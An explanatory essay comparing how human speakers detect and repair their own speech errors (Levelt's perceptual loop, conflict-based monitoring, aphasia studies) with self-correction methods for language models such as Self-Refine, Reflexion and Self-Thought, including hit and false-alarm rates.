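# Human self-monitoring of speech and self-correction loops in language models

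## Speech errors, language models and the steps of a correction loop

People catch many of their own speech errors, some before saying them aloud. Psycholinguists, who study how people produce and understand language, call this self-monitoring and have argued for more than forty years about how it works. Developers now prompt and train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to check their own text, revise it and in some cases learn from it. This looks similar to self-monitoring, and parts of the comparison hold. Judging which parts requires knowing how a person and a program each arrive at the next word.

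### A slip of the tongue, from message to sound

The psycholinguist Willem Levelt asked 53 Dutch speakers to describe patterns of coloured dots well enough for a listener to draw them, and analysed 959 self-repairs from the recordings (Levelt, 1983, *Monitoring and self-repair in speech*). The most common kind is shown in this example, given here in English: "Go from left again to, uh..., from pink again to blue." The speaker said "left" instead of "pink", continued for three more syllables, stopped, said "uh", then went back to "from" and supplied the right word.

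Before choosing any of those words, the speaker had to form a message. This meant deciding what to express, here that the route runs from the pink dot to the blue one, and in what order, since a pattern has two dimensions and speech has one. *The ability to speak* (Levelt, 1995) treats the message as a structure of concepts for which the language has words. The speaker then retrieves those words from a mental store of tens of thousands, at two or three a second in normal conversation and mostly without attention.

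A model by Levelt's colleague Ardi Roelofs shows how the wrong one can slip through. An active concept passes activation to its own word, and a little leaks to related concepts and on to their words. The concept SHEEP strongly activates "sheep", and weakly activates "goat", because both are animals and both give milk. At any instant the chance of selecting a word equals its share of the total:

P(word) = activation of that word ÷ summed activation of all words

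"Goat" therefore always has a small chance of being chosen, and most wrong word choices should resemble the intended word in meaning. Levelt's colour names fit this reasonably well. Between a third and more than half of the wrong colours were neighbours of the right one, depending on how strictly one defines similarity, and orange for pink was the most frequent. "Left" for "pink" is odder. Direction words are common in such descriptions, so "left" may have been active when a colour name was due, but one cannot tell from the recording.

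The speaker also has to fit the words into a sentence, and this step does not depend on meaning. Speakers make slips like "Seymour sliced the knife with a salami," which is grammatical. The speaker then plans the sounds. Each word's sounds become available as separate segments, which the speaker fits one after another into a rhythmic frame and groups into syllables. Errors at this stage can swap sounds between words, as when a minister at a wedding says "With this wing I thee red." The result is a phonetic plan, a set of instructions that the lungs, larynx and mouth then carry out. In the pink-dot slip, the speaker made no error after choosing the word "left."

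### Inner speech and the speech monitor

Inner speech is the part of the speech plan that a speaker can access before or without saying it aloud. Levelt and Linda Wheeldon probed it by having Dutch subjects listen to an English word such as "hitch-hiker", think of the Dutch translation ("lifter") without saying it, and press a button if it contained a given sound, such as /f/. The subjects could do this, and they took longer when the sound came later in the word. Evidently, people can inspect the sounds of a word they never speak, and those sounds become available in order.

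The speech monitor is the process that lets speakers notice that what they said, or were about to say, is wrong. It has an external channel, which is hearing oneself, and an internal channel, which checks speech before articulation. The main evidence for the internal channel is how quickly speakers stop after an error. In *Towards a New Model of Verbal Monitoring*, a review of the field, Gauvin and Hartsuiker (2020) put the time needed to hear an error, recognise it and stop at 350 to 400 milliseconds. But a speaker who means to say "horizontal" and starts to say "vertical" may stop at "v-". *Self-Monitoring in Speaking* gives delays between error and interruption as short as 100 to 150 milliseconds, too short for the speaker to have detected the error by hearing it. People also report errors when they recite silently, or when loud noise drowns out their voice.

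The dispute is over how the internal channel works. In Levelt's perceptual loop theory, speakers check their inner speech with the system they use to understand other people. In conflict monitoring theories, the error signal comes from competition between candidate words or sounds during production.

A self-repair is overt if the speaker corrects an error after saying it, as with "left". It is covert if the speaker makes the correction before the error is spoken, so that a listener hears at most a hesitation or a repeated word, as in "then right, uh, grey". A quarter of Levelt's 959 repairs were covert. These are hard to use as evidence because researchers can't tell from the recording what the speaker was about to say, or whether it was wrong.

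### How often speakers err, and how often they repair

Counts of speech errors depend heavily on who is listening and what they are listening to. The textbook figure for healthy adults, which Riès repeats in *Monitoring and Control*, is about one error per thousand words. Garnham, Shillcock and colleagues report a similar rate in *Slips of the tongue in the London-Lund corpus of spontaneous conversation*. They searched transcripts of British conversations, 34 texts with at least 5,000 words each, and found 191 slips, or at most one per 890 words. They regarded this count as conservative because they had no access to the tapes and excluded every case that could have been a deliberate change of plan.

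Counting errors from audio gives a much higher rate. *Simon Fraser University Speech Error Database* (Alderete, 2025) describes a database for which trained listeners went through some 360 hours of mostly unscripted English podcasts and logged an error every 2.43 minutes. Alderete estimates that they caught only about one in three errors, and that the true rate is at least one every 48.5 seconds. At 150 words a minute, a common speaking rate, that is roughly one error per 120 words, some seven times the rate in the British transcripts. Half of the errors in the database are sound errors, which are easily lost in transcription. The higher figure is probably closer to the true rate for everyday talk, although podcasters don't represent all speakers.

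Speakers revise their speech more often than they make errors. Gauvin and Hartsuiker report that about one utterance in ten in natural speech is revised, and *Speech monitoring and phonologically-mediated eye gaze in language perception and production* gives the same figure for both conversation and monologue. Many of these revisions do not correct an error. In Levelt's corpus of pattern descriptions, 42% of repairs dealt with an error, while 30% replaced a correct phrase with a clearer or more fitting one, as when "a blue spot" became "a blue disc".

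According to figures cited by Gauvin and Hartsuiker, speakers corrected 70 to 80% of the sound errors and 50 to 63% of the word errors that the philologist Rudolf Meringer noted down from German conversation in the 1890s. These rates are likely too high because, as Nooteboom points out in *Self-monitoring for speech errors in novel phrases and phrasal lexical items*, a repair interrupts fluent speech and so catches the collector's attention, whereas an uncorrected slip easily goes unnoticed.

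Levelt avoided this problem for colour names by comparing every one in the 2,809 descriptions with the pattern the speaker had been looking at. He found 472 wrong names, of which the speakers had corrected 218, or 46%. The correction rate ranged from about 15% for some colour names in the middle of a phrase to 57% for those at the end. The 46% figure is the most trustworthy available estimate of the share of errors that speakers correct, but it comes from one task in one language, and speakers who misread a colour had no slip to notice.

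### How a language model produces text

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, called the context, the model computes a score z for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

P(token i) = exp(z_i / T) ÷ Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Raising the temperature, T, gives less likely tokens a greater chance of being picked. The program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the model again for the next one, so an answer of a thousand tokens takes a thousand runs.

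Like Roelofs's rule, the formula makes a candidate's chance of selection equal to its share of a total. Not much follows from this similarity, because the words in Roelofs's model compete to express a message that the speaker has already settled on. A language model's design has no separate message stage, though its internal activity may well contain something like a plan.

A more important difference is that ordinary generation has no step that removes a token once it has been chosen. Suppose a user asks for 7 × 8 and the model outputs "54". The model can go on to produce "no, 56", but the 54 remains part of the input for every later token. (Software around the model can delete text and start again, and some systems do.) In this respect every token resembles overt speech. Many current models produce a long stretch of working before the answer, which the product may hide from the user. A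 mistake in that working also stays in the context, because the working consists of emitted tokens like any others, even though it looks like inner speech from outside.

The scores come from training. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's weights, its internal numbers, so that it predicts the next token in a very large body of text. Post-training is everything they do afterwards to turn this predictor into a useful assistant. Some of it uses examples of good answers, and some uses a reward signal, which is a number rating the model's output. That number may come from people's preferences, from another model that imitates those preferences, or from an automatic test such as whether a program runs. Training then makes highly rated outputs more likely. A model learns to correct itself this way only to the extent that correction raises the reward.

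### The steps of the loop

A correction loop, in a person or a program, has up to seven steps: draft, check, decide, stop, repair, grade and train. The pink-dot speaker went through the first five in a second or two. The draft was the speech plan containing "left", and the speaker checked it, or the sound of it, against the message. Deciding is a separate step because Levelt's monitor raises an alarm only when a mismatch exceeds certain criteria. The speaker then stopped after "to" and began the repair at "from".

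Grading has no obvious place in this episode because nobody told the speaker whether "pink" was right, though a listener may do so in conversation. Learning does have a human counterpart. In *Monitoring and control in language production*, Nozari and Novick say that monitoring serves both to correct errors already made and to keep them from recurring. Preventing recurrence involves lasting changes as well as temporary adjustments.

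For a language model, the draft is a first answer or part of one. The check may be a second pass by the same model, a pass by another model, or a tool that runs the code or looks up the fact. The next step determines whether the draft changes. Afterwards, a person or a program may grade the result, and developers may train a model on the versions that scored well.

These loops run over different spans. The simplest runs between drafts, when the model completes an answer, receives a prompt to review it, and writes a second version with the first still in its context. A loop can also run within one answer, when the model abandons one line of reasoning partway and starts another. This is most like the spoken repair "left, uh, pink", and it is the case where stopping matters. The slowest loop runs across training rounds, when the output of one version of a model becomes training data for the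 next, which can then learn to repeat an error that got past the check.

### Four outcomes of a check

A check can succeed in two ways and fail in two. Take the question 7 × 8 again, whose answer is 56.

| First answer | The model changes it | The model keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| 54 (wrong) | Hit: 54 becomes 56 | Miss: 54 stays |
| 56 (right) | False alarm: 56 becomes 54 | Correct rejection: 56 stays |

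If a model changes a wrong answer of 54 to 58, which is also wrong, the check has worked but the repair has failed. A simple count of right and wrong answers does not show this.

A monitor that catches more errors (hits) also tends to flag more correct words (false alarms). Nozari and Novick represent correct and mistaken attempts at a word as two overlapping distributions along a scale of internal conflict. In a healthy, practised speaker, the distributions are well separated, so a threshold between them catches most errors and seldom flags a correct word. In a damaged or immature system, they overlap more, so any threshold either misses many errors or flags many correct words.

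Speech researchers know far more about one row of the table than the other. Levelt's 46% is a hit rate, and the remaining 54% are misses. He had no comparable figure for false alarms, because a speaker who hesitates over a correct word and then says it leaves only an "uh", and Levelt notes that nobody can tell this from a real covert repair. A model's false alarm is visible, and it does more harm than a pause because it leaves the user with a wrong answer in place of a right one.

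### Where the analogy stops

Two systems can perform the same function through different mechanisms. Nozari and Novick argue that, even within a single brain, speech and other actions might follow the same principle of error detection without using the same neural resources. A brain and a language model differ more than two systems within one brain do, so the fact that both revise their words is very weak evidence that they do it in the same way.

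Human speech errors also differ from many language model errors. Alderete defines a speech error as "an unintended, nonhabitual deviation from a speech plan." Someone who says that Sydney is the capital of Australia because they believe it has not made a slip, so speech monitoring will not catch the mistake. Many wrong answers from language models are of this sort, because the model held no right answer for the output to deviate from. Others do look like slips, and whether a second look can help depends heavily on the kind of error. The definition also excludes habits, so research on slips offers little help in catching a phrase that a model uses in every other answer.

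Research on speech monitoring and research on language models also differ in the size of the unit they study. Most experiments on monitoring concern single words. In a typical task, people name a picture of a truck while ignoring the word "car" printed across it, and the experimenter knows the one right response in advance. *Monitoring, control and repair in word production*, a recent survey of the theories, uses the spoken word as its unit throughout. Levelt had recordings of complete descriptions, but he too used single colour names to count the errors that speakers had missed. Research on models mostly scores whole answers. A proof may run to thousands of tokens, and its last line can be correct even when an earlier step is faulty.

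## Checking by re-reading one's own words

The most direct way to check a sentence is to take it in as a listener or reader would and ask whether it means what it should. In Levelt's perceptual loop theory, speakers do this continually, even with words they have not yet said. The best-known early self-correction methods for language models similarly give the model its own answer as input and ask it to find faults. Both kinds of check need something to compare the words with, and people and models differ most in what they use for this comparison.

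### The perceptual loop, step by step

In Levelt's model, the formulator turns a message into a phonetic plan, which Levelt equates with inner speech. The speaker also has a parser, Levelt's term for everything a person uses to understand spoken language.

The perceptual loop feeds the speaker's own output into that parser, as inner speech before articulation and as overt speech through the ears. The parser works out what message the words convey, and a monitor compares that message with the intended one, which is still in working memory. If the two differ by more than some threshold, the monitor sends an alarm to working memory, and the speaker becomes aware of the trouble and can act on it. The monitor also checks speech against general standards such as grammar, loudness and speed.

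In *The Perceptual Loop Theory Not Disconfirmed*, Levelt (1992) replied to Donald MacKay using the example of a speaker who intends to express the notion TABLE but says "chair". MacKay objected that a check starting from sounds could not catch this error, because nothing is wrong with the sounds. Levelt answered that listeners also start from sounds, yet they notice when someone points at a chair and says "table". The speaker's error is a mismatch between the intended meaning and the meaning the parser derives from the spoken word.

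Levelt had two main reasons for preferring this theory in 1983. First, people can already detect odd sounds, bad grammar and confused meanings in the speech of others, so if they use the same ability to check their own speech, they need no second error detector. Second, speakers seem to have access to what they want to say and to the finished wording, but not to the steps in between. The second reason is weaker, because a monitor inside the production system could work without the speaker being aware of it.

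The theory also implies that when the parser mishears a correct word, the speaker should sometimes raise a false alarm and "correct" the word by repeating it. MacKay derived this prediction, and Levelt accepted it and recalled doing this himself. Apparently nobody had looked for such cases, and collectors of speech errors do not normally record repeated words.

### What speakers noticed in the dot patterns

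Levelt's evidence in 1983 came from speakers' descriptions of coloured dots. They made about one repair for every three descriptions, though one speaker made a single repair and another made 49. At least two judges classified each repair. In the largest set that the same pair judged, they agreed on the category of 73% of the repairs before discussing the rest.

The speakers corrected 369 wrong words, but only 22 errors of syntax and 8 of sound. They also repaired phrases that contained no error. One speaker began "in the middle" and changed this to "in the middle of the paper", since a listener might have thought of the middle of the pattern. The first version matched what the speaker meant, so to see the problem, the speaker had to consider how someone else would understand the words. A check through comprehension makes this possible.

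Detection also depended on where in the phrase an error fell. The correction rate was 57% for the 329 colour-name errors at the end of a phrase. The totals imply a rate of only about one in five for the 143 that came earlier, so the overall 46% is an average of two quite different rates.

Levelt concluded that speakers attend more to their own speech towards the end of a phrase. Speakers who stopped right at the wrong word were at a phrase boundary at least as often as those who carried on for a while (74% of cases against 66%). They should have been there less often if speakers noticed errors equally well everywhere and simply waited for the end of the phrase to stop. If inner speech becomes available roughly phrase by phrase, a check that reads it should work the same way. However, a speaker may also have a little more time at the end of a phrase, which would help any kind of monitor.

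In a quarter of the repairs, the speaker continued at least one syllable past the trouble spot. Levelt took this as evidence against a monitor inside word retrieval, because such a monitor could have detected the wrong word as soon as the speaker selected it. He did not consider any of these findings decisive.

### Whether comprehension is fast enough

The argument for an inner loop rests on timing. Hearing an error, recognising it and stopping takes 350 to 400 milliseconds. Levelt allowed 200 or less for stopping, which leaves at least 150 to 200 for hearing and recognising. Yet in experiments by Sieb Nooteboom and Hugo Quené, which Gauvin and Hartsuiker review, the times from the start of an error to the interruption formed two clusters about 500 milliseconds apart, and the earlier one peaked at around 140. If the whole check takes 350 to 400 milliseconds, one that ends at 140 must have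 begun 210 to 260 milliseconds before the speaker started to say the error. It could have begun later than that, since inner speech does not have to pass through the ears.

Hartsuiker and Kolk (2001), in *Error monitoring in speech production*, tested whether comprehension could work at this speed. They turned Levelt's theory into a computer model based on estimated durations for the stages of production and comprehension. They added the assumption that speakers plan the interruption and the repair in parallel, which helps explain why a repair can follow the interruption in under 200 milliseconds.

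With its inner loop in place, Hartsuiker and Kolk's model reproduced the measured intervals between error and interruption and between interruption and repair, as well as the way both shrink when people talk faster. When they removed the inner loop, the model took much longer to interrupt itself than real speakers do. The simulation shows that an inner check through comprehension would be fast enough, but not that speakers use one, because any other early check of similar speed would fit the same data.

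Noise experiments give more direct evidence. James Lackner and Betty Tuller had people speak while loud noise masked their voices. The speakers detected fewer errors than usual but detected them faster, which Levelt took as a sign that they were relying on the shorter, internal route. Noise reduced detection of voicing errors, such as "d" for "t", from 72% to 19%, but reduced detection of errors in where the tongue or lips form a sound, such as "d" for "g", only from 92% to 84%. Gauvin and Hartsuiker point out that speakers may feel the position of the tongue, or hear themselves through the bones of the skull. If so, noise does not isolate inner speech as fully as Levelt's argument requires.

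Nooteboom and Quené later found that loud noise had no effect on how many errors speakers detected late. This is harder to reconcile with the theory, because noise should reduce the second cluster of interruptions if it comes from speakers hearing themselves. Some people with brain damage also understand speech well but miss their own errors, which is difficult to explain if the same comprehension system handles both tasks.

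### Slips that speakers hold back

To study errors that speakers never say aloud, researchers need to know which error a speaker was likely to make. The SLIP task (short for "spoonerisms of laboratory-induced predisposition") lets them predict this. Participants silently read pairs of words and occasionally have to say one pair aloud. In an example from *Running away from phonological ambiguity, we stumble upon our words*, participants read "barred dorm" and "bought dog" before "darn bore". The earlier pairs prepare them for a "b" followed by a "d", so some people say "barn door".

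Experimenters can also choose a word pair that becomes obscene when its first sounds are swapped, such as "tool kits" but not "tool carts". According to the studies Gauvin and Hartsuiker review, people swap the sounds less often when the result would be obscene. Their skin conductance, a measure of emotional arousal, also rises on trials with these pairs, even when they say the right words. The natural explanation is that the obscene phrase formed internally and the speaker suppressed it. But a participant might have noticed the potential obscenity while reading the words on the screen, which would raise arousal without any slip in the speech plan.

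*Slips of the tongue in patients with Gilles de la Tourette syndrome* reports a similar pattern in people with Tourette syndrome and in a comparison group. Participants made fewer taboo slips than neutral ones and took longer to start speaking on taboo trials, as expected if suppression takes an extra step. However, they made few slips of any kind.

Speakers seem to adapt this check to the setting. Sound slips normally produce real words more often than chance predicts, as if speakers were filtering out nonsense. This bias disappears when the surrounding items in the experiment are nonsense words. Speakers therefore have some control over what counts as an error, as Levelt's account of the monitor allows.

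None of this shows how the check gets its information. Wagner-Altendorf, Gottschlich and colleagues (2020), in *The Suppression of Taboo Word Spoonerisms Is Associated With Altered Medial Frontal Negativity*, used the same task but described it as a competition between two speech plans, one of which the speaker must inhibit. On that account, a speaker could hold back an obscenity without the comprehension system processing it.

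### Speakers who heard themselves say another word

Levelt's comparison works only if the intended message is definite enough for the speaker to notice a wrong word. Lind, Hall and colleagues (2014), in *Speakers’ acceptance of Real-Time Speech Exchange indicates that we use auditory feedback*, tested this by changing what speakers heard themselves say. Their 78 Swedish participants did a Stroop task, in which they named the colour a colour word was printed in and ignored the word itself. If the word "green" appears in grey letters, the right answer is "grey".

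The participants heard their own voices through sound-isolating headphones. During the test, the experimenters secretly recorded them saying "grå" (grey) and "grön" (green). On four of the 250 trials, a computer blocked the live voice and played the other word at the moment the person spoke. The question "What did you say?" then appeared on the screen.

When the playback was within 5 to 20 milliseconds of the voice, participants noticed something odd on 32% of trials and were certain on only 4%. With poorer timing, they noticed the exchange on about 55% of trials. On 85% of the trials where they noticed nothing, they thought they had said the inserted word themselves.

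Lind and colleagues argue that a speaker with a definite message should have recognised that the inserted word was not their own. They propose instead that people often begin speaking with only a rough idea of what they want to say, and listen to their own voice to work out what they have said. Lind, Hall and colleagues (2014) call this "self-comprehension" in *Auditory feedback of one's own voice is used for high-level semantic monitoring*.

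Meekings, Boebinger and colleagues (2015), in *Do We Know What We're Saying*, recalculated the detection rate as 73% by including badly timed exchanges and trials after a participant had already caught an exchange. Lind, Hall and colleagues (2015), in *Auditory feedback is used for self comprehension*, replied that someone who has caught one exchange starts listening for the next. Counting only each person's first exchange, whatever its timing, gives 38%. That is probably the fairest single figure, because it excludes trials from alerted participants and doesn't select for good timing.

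Meekings and colleagues also objected that people hear their own voice mainly through bone, so the voice in the headphones was not the one they normally hear. Lind and colleagues expect that a more natural voice would have fooled people more often, which is plausible but untested.

The similarity between the two Swedish words may also have mattered. In *Halting in single word production*, speakers named pictures and tried to stop when they heard or saw a word that differed from the picture's name. Their success depended on how similar that word sounded to the name. If the monitor compares sounds as well as meanings, "grå" and "grön" are easy to confuse.

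The participants' answers complicate the claim that they lacked a fixed intention. In 15 of the 91 undetected exchanges, people openly corrected themselves, for instance by saying "no, grey". In another 27, they gave the right colour and explained afterwards that they thought they had misspoken and were correcting it. Levelt's loop should produce these 42 responses when speakers hear false feedback, because they would compare the wrong word with the right one and make a repair. In 35 other exchanges, people reported the word they had heard, but someone who believes they have misspoken would also give that answer to "What did you say?" The remaining 14 were unclear.

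The participants often did have a standard to compare with, unsurprisingly, since the task had just shown them the right answer. But they lacked a reliable record of what they had said. If an inner channel had just read the plan for "grey", either it left no such record or what they heard overrode it. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against a dominant inner channel during speech than against a stored intention. Intentions may well be vaguer in free conversation, and Lind and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how far the result carries over.

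### Draft, critique and revision in language models

Three early methods made language models read and revise their own answers. These methods are now mostly of historical interest because many current models learn during training to check their work before answering. Newer methods still use the same cycle of reading and revising.

Anthropic's Constitutional AI, published in December 2022, used critique and revision to produce training data. A model first answered a request designed to elicit a harmful answer. Anthropic then prompted it to criticise its answer in light of a written principle, such as avoiding help with illegal acts, and to rewrite the answer. The cycle could repeat with other principles. Anthropic trained a model on the rewritten answers so that it would give such answers straight away. A later stage of training used a model's preferences between pairs of answers.

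Self-Refine, which Aman Madaan and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies the cycle while the model is in use and needs no training. A single model writes an answer, gives feedback on it and revises the answer based on that feedback. It repeats this until it finds no more errors or reaches a set limit. The method is a form of intrinsic self-correction, in which the model revises its answer without information from tools, people or other models.

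In Reflexion, which Noah Shinn and colleagues introduced in the same year, a model attempts a task several times. After each attempt, it receives an evaluation and writes a note on what went wrong, which it reads before trying again. *Beyond Output Critique* (Wan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that the original version used the correct answers in its evaluations. That is external feedback, so the results don't show what a model can achieve by rereading alone.

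A small puzzle shows the cycle at work. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers into an expression that equals 24, using each number exactly once. Suppose the numbers are 7, 7, 8 and 11, and the model's draft is:

8 × (11 − 7) − 7 = 24

The program sends the puzzle and the draft back to the model and asks for errors. The critique might be that 11 − 7 is 4, 8 × 4 is 32, and 32 − 7 is 25, so the expression misses the target by one. The program adds this critique to the input and asks for a revision. The model now answers:

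8 × (7 + 7 − 11) = 24

This is correct, but the model could equally have written 8 × (11 − 8) = 24. A second critique that checked only the arithmetic would pass this expression, even though it uses 8 twice and leaves out both 7s, and so doesn't solve the puzzle.

### What the model compares its draft with

The cycle resembles the external channel of Levelt's loop because the model reads finished words, interprets them and flags a mismatch that a later step can use.

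A language model uses the same weights to write a draft and to read it, whereas Levelt assumes that a person's formulator and parser are separate except for some shared knowledge, such as the mental store of words. This difference matters less than it might seem for errors of belief, because people and models both tend to miss these errors when they reread.

Speakers and models differ more in what they check their words against. In Levelt's theory, a speaker forms the message before the words and keeps it in working memory for a while afterwards. A model can compare its draft with the user's request, which normally remains in the context. But the request is not a message in Levelt's sense, because the model still has to work out what would satisfy it. It does this once when drafting and again when criticising, and the two interpretations may differ. Even if the model had a plan while drafting,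 Self-Refine doesn't record that plan or guarantee that the critique will use it. The model may instead infer the draft's purpose from the draft itself, much as Lind and colleagues think speakers learn what they have said by listening to themselves.

### Restating the task before correcting the answer

Wan and colleagues' method, Self-Thought, is a current descendant of Self-Refine that gives the model a written standard to work from. They call the added step task abstraction or distillation. After the first answer, the model doesn't look for faults. It writes a structured description of the problem, listing the given values, the constraints, the general type of problem and sometimes the required form of the answer. It then solves the problem again with this description in front of it. If x is the task, y_t the current answer and d_t the description, one round is:

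d_t ~ P(· | abstraction prompt, x, y_t)

y_{t+1} ~ P(· | solving prompt, x, y_t, d_t)

Here "~ P(· | ...)" means the model generates text given everything after the bar. For the puzzle above, the description would state that the answer must use 7, 7, 8 and 11 once each and equal 24. With that rule written out, the model is less likely to produce 8 × (11 − 8).

Wan and colleagues tested the method on the Game of 24, sorting words, finding checkmate in one move, and two years of the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers across the five tasks after one round of correction. Reflexion was run without access to the correct answers.

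| Model | First answer | Self-Refine | Reflexion | Self-Thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 30 | 25 | 23 | 54 |
| GPT-4o | 34 | 36 | 34 | 51 |
| o3-mini | 73 | 70 | 72 | 78 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69 | 61 | 55 | 72 |

Self-Thought produced its largest gain with GPT-4o-mini on the Game of 24, where accuracy rose from 39% to 88%. It changed wrong answers to right ones on 51% of the puzzles and right answers to wrong ones on 2%. Self-Refine corrected answers on 11% of the puzzles but introduced errors on 24%, so it lowered accuracy, a common risk when models criticise their own answers.

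The method helped much less with o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which already reasoned at length before answering. On the 2024 AIME, DeepSeek-R1 corrected three of its 30 answers but changed three others from right to wrong. Some gains also look larger than they are because the test sets are small. Wan and colleagues report an improvement of nearly 200% for GPT-4o-mini on the 2025 AIME, where it went from two correct answers to six. All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025 and have since been replaced by far stronger ones, so the table is better evidence that the extra step helps than of how much a current model would gain from it.

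Self-Thought uses more computation than a single answer, so Wan and colleagues also compared it with taking the most common of three or five answers from o3-mini. Self-Thought did as well or better. On the AIME problems, they also tried replacing the structured description with an ordinary prose summary, with a similar number of steps. The summary did clearly worse, so Self-Thought's gain does not come only from giving the model another pass. Most of the improvement came in the first two or three rounds.

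The written description only partly fills the role of Levelt's message. A speaker forms the message before choosing the words, whereas the model writes the description with its first answer still in context, so a misreading in that answer can carry over. The method also has no step that compares the first answer with the description and reports where they disagree. It may work more by giving the model a better-prepared second attempt than by detecting errors.

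A variant called Distil-Thought gives smaller models a description written by GPT-4o-mini. With this description, the average score of Llama-3.3-70B rose from 28% to 62%, compared with 44% when it used its own descriptions. For Qwen-2.5-7B, a much smaller model, the average rose from 11% to 28% with the borrowed description and to 22% with its own. The gains from the borrowed description are not intrinsic self-correction, because the description comes from another model. Choosing it also required knowing the right answers, since Wan and colleagues picked it at random from cases in which GPT-4o-mini had successfully corrected its first answer.

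## Checking by signals from inside the production process

Re-reading compares finished words with a standard, such as the intended message or a written description of the task. Another kind of check needs no standard and looks at how a word was chosen, treating close competition between candidates as a warning that the choice may be wrong. In 2011 Nazbanou Nozari, Gary Dell and Myrna Schwartz proposed that speakers detect their errors this way, and a language model's token probabilities offer a similar signal. In both cases, the closeness of the competition is only a rough guide to whether the choice was right.

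### Conflict between candidate words

The proposal builds on Dell's two-step model of word production, a network with layers for features of meaning, for words and for speech sounds. To name a picture of a cat, the network activates features such as FELINE and ANIMAL. These activate "cat" and, as in Roelofs's model, related words such as "dog". After a fixed number of time steps, the network selects the most active word and gives it a jolt of activation. The activation spreads to the word's sounds, and the network selects the most active sounds. Random noise occasionally makes "dog" more active than "cat", so the network selects the wrong word.

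Conflict is the closeness of the top two candidates. Burgess and Nozari (2022), in *A conflict-based model of speech error repairs in humans*, calculate it at the moment of selection, T, from the two activations, A:

Point conflict = ln(1 ÷ |A(cat, T) − A(dog, T)|)

Suppose "cat" has an activation of 0.10 and "dog" 0.02. The gap is 0.08, and conflict is ln(1/0.08), or about 2.5. If the activations are 0.060 and 0.055, the gap is 0.005 and conflict is ln(1/0.005), or about 5.3. With a cutoff of 4.25, one of the values Burgess and Nozari tried, the monitor flags any gap smaller than about 0.014, which includes the second case but not the first.

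The formula uses the absolute difference, so it ignores which word scored higher. If noise had put "dog" at 0.10 and "cat" at 0.02, conflict would again be 2.5 and the error would go undetected. The account therefore depends on errors coming mostly from near ties. They do in the simulations of Burgess and Nozari, where average conflict was 2.6 standard deviations higher on errors than on correct words. If both sets of scores were normally distributed with equal spread, a random error would show more conflict than a random correct word about 97% of the time. But noise causes every error in this network, so this figure is best read as what the mechanism could achieve under good conditions.

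The monitor's task is harder than this suggests because errors are rare. According to Gauvin and Hartsuiker, the original model's cutoff caught about half the errors and flagged fewer than 1% of correct words. At the textbook rate of one error per thousand words, that monitor would catch one of the two errors in two thousand words and might raise nearly twenty false alarms. Healthy speakers would need a stricter cutoff or activations that are much better separated.

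Conflict is an attractive error signal because it requires no copy of the right answer. The phonetician John Laver had earlier proposed that each stage of production has its own small monitor with access to that stage's target. An obvious objection is that if the target was available at that stage, the speaker should have produced it. Nozari (2020), in *A Comprehension- or a Production-Based Monitor?*, compares conflict to smoke, which lets a smoke detector signal a fire without any information about what a fire is. Conflict can also be useful before an error occurs, since a speaker could respond to high conflict by taking longer to select a word, until one candidate becomes stronger than the others.

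### What people with aphasia notice

Aphasia is a loss of language ability after brain damage, often from a stroke. If speakers check their words through comprehension, patients who understand speech poorly should miss their own errors, and those who understand it well should catch them. Some patients in each group do the opposite.

One woman with physically intact hearing could barely recognise speech or everyday sounds such as typing, yet she corrected, or tried to correct, many of her sound errors. She ignored her errors of meaning. Some of the patients who understood speech well but missed their own errors could catch other people's. Gauvin and Hartsuiker also describe a patient, G., who detected 84% of sound errors when listening, almost the same as healthy listeners, but successfully repaired only 38% of those in G.'s own speech. This case is weaker evidence than the gap between these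 figures suggests, because a failed repair still shows that the speaker noticed a problem.

Individual cases show that patients' ability to detect errors does not always match their comprehension, but they do not show what detection normally depends on. *Is comprehension necessary for error detection?* (Nozari, 2011) therefore compared patients with one another, using the two-step model to estimate the strength of each patient's connections from meaning to words and from words to sounds. When these connections are weak, competing candidates have similar activation even when the patient says the right word, so conflict between them is a less reliable sign of an error. Patients' ability to detect errors correlated strongly with their estimated production skills, but not significantly with their comprehension.

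The correlations were also specific to the stage at which the error arose. Across 29 patients, the strength of the connections from meaning to words predicted how many semantic errors, such as "dog" for "cat", a patient detected. It did not predict how many sound errors a patient detected, which correlated with the strength of the connections from words to sounds. Nozari reports that detecting word errors was also related to production skill in 62 children and in 20 bilinguals speaking their second language.

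These results depend on what counts as detecting an error. In *Criteria for error detection and repair in aphasia*, Nozari counts any sign that the patient rejected the response. For a picture of a cat, "dog... cat", "dog... no" and even "dog... cow" all qualify. Nozari notes, but does not solve, the problem that a patient might reject an answer only because the examiner showed no approval.

Patients sometimes give answers like "dog... no", rejecting a word without having another to offer. In a study by Schuchard, Middleton and Schwartz, such rejections were much more common after semantic errors (38%) than after sound errors (8%), and came faster than repairs. Nozari takes them as evidence that detecting an error doesn't require a target. But a check through comprehension could also produce them, since someone who means the concept CAT and hears "dog" can reject the word before finding the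 right one. A better example is a patient who said "igloo" correctly several times but kept trying to say it, which is odd for a speaker with a clear standard to compare with.

### Roelofs's defence and Nozari's reply

Roelofs defends checking through comprehension in *Self-Monitoring in Speaking*. His version keeps Levelt's inner loop, but the monitor compares what the speaker selected at each stage with what the comprehension system recognises. If this comparison were damaged, a patient would understand other people but miss their own errors. Damage to the processing of outside sounds would make other people hard to understand, but the patient would still catch their own errors because inner speech bypasses that processing. The woman who couldn't recognise sounds fits this account well. She could pick out pictures whose names rhymed, so she still had access to the sounds of words she had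 not spoken.

Roelofs also questions whether the group data reflect conflict, because a patient who says "dog... no" has already said "dog" aloud and may simply have heard the error. Nozari and her colleagues themselves accept that people check their overt speech through comprehension. Dean and colleagues, using other methods, did find that comprehension and self-monitoring correlated in a different group of 48 stroke patients.

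Nozari's best reply is that the types of error patients detect match the stages of production that work best in them. For example, patients with the strongest connections from meaning to words are the best at catching semantic errors. A monitor that receives only the finished word, whether through the ears or through inner speech, has no obvious reason to produce this pattern. Roelofs (2020), in *On (Correctly Representing) Comprehension-Based Monitoring in Speaking*, repeats that self-monitoring involves an extra comparison and an internal connection, but does not address the pattern. His explanation is hard to test because it can fit almost any combination of good or bad comprehension with good or bad monitoring. The conflict account shares some of this flexibility, since Nozari concedes that a patient who tolerates more false alarms could break the expected link between production skill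 and error detection.

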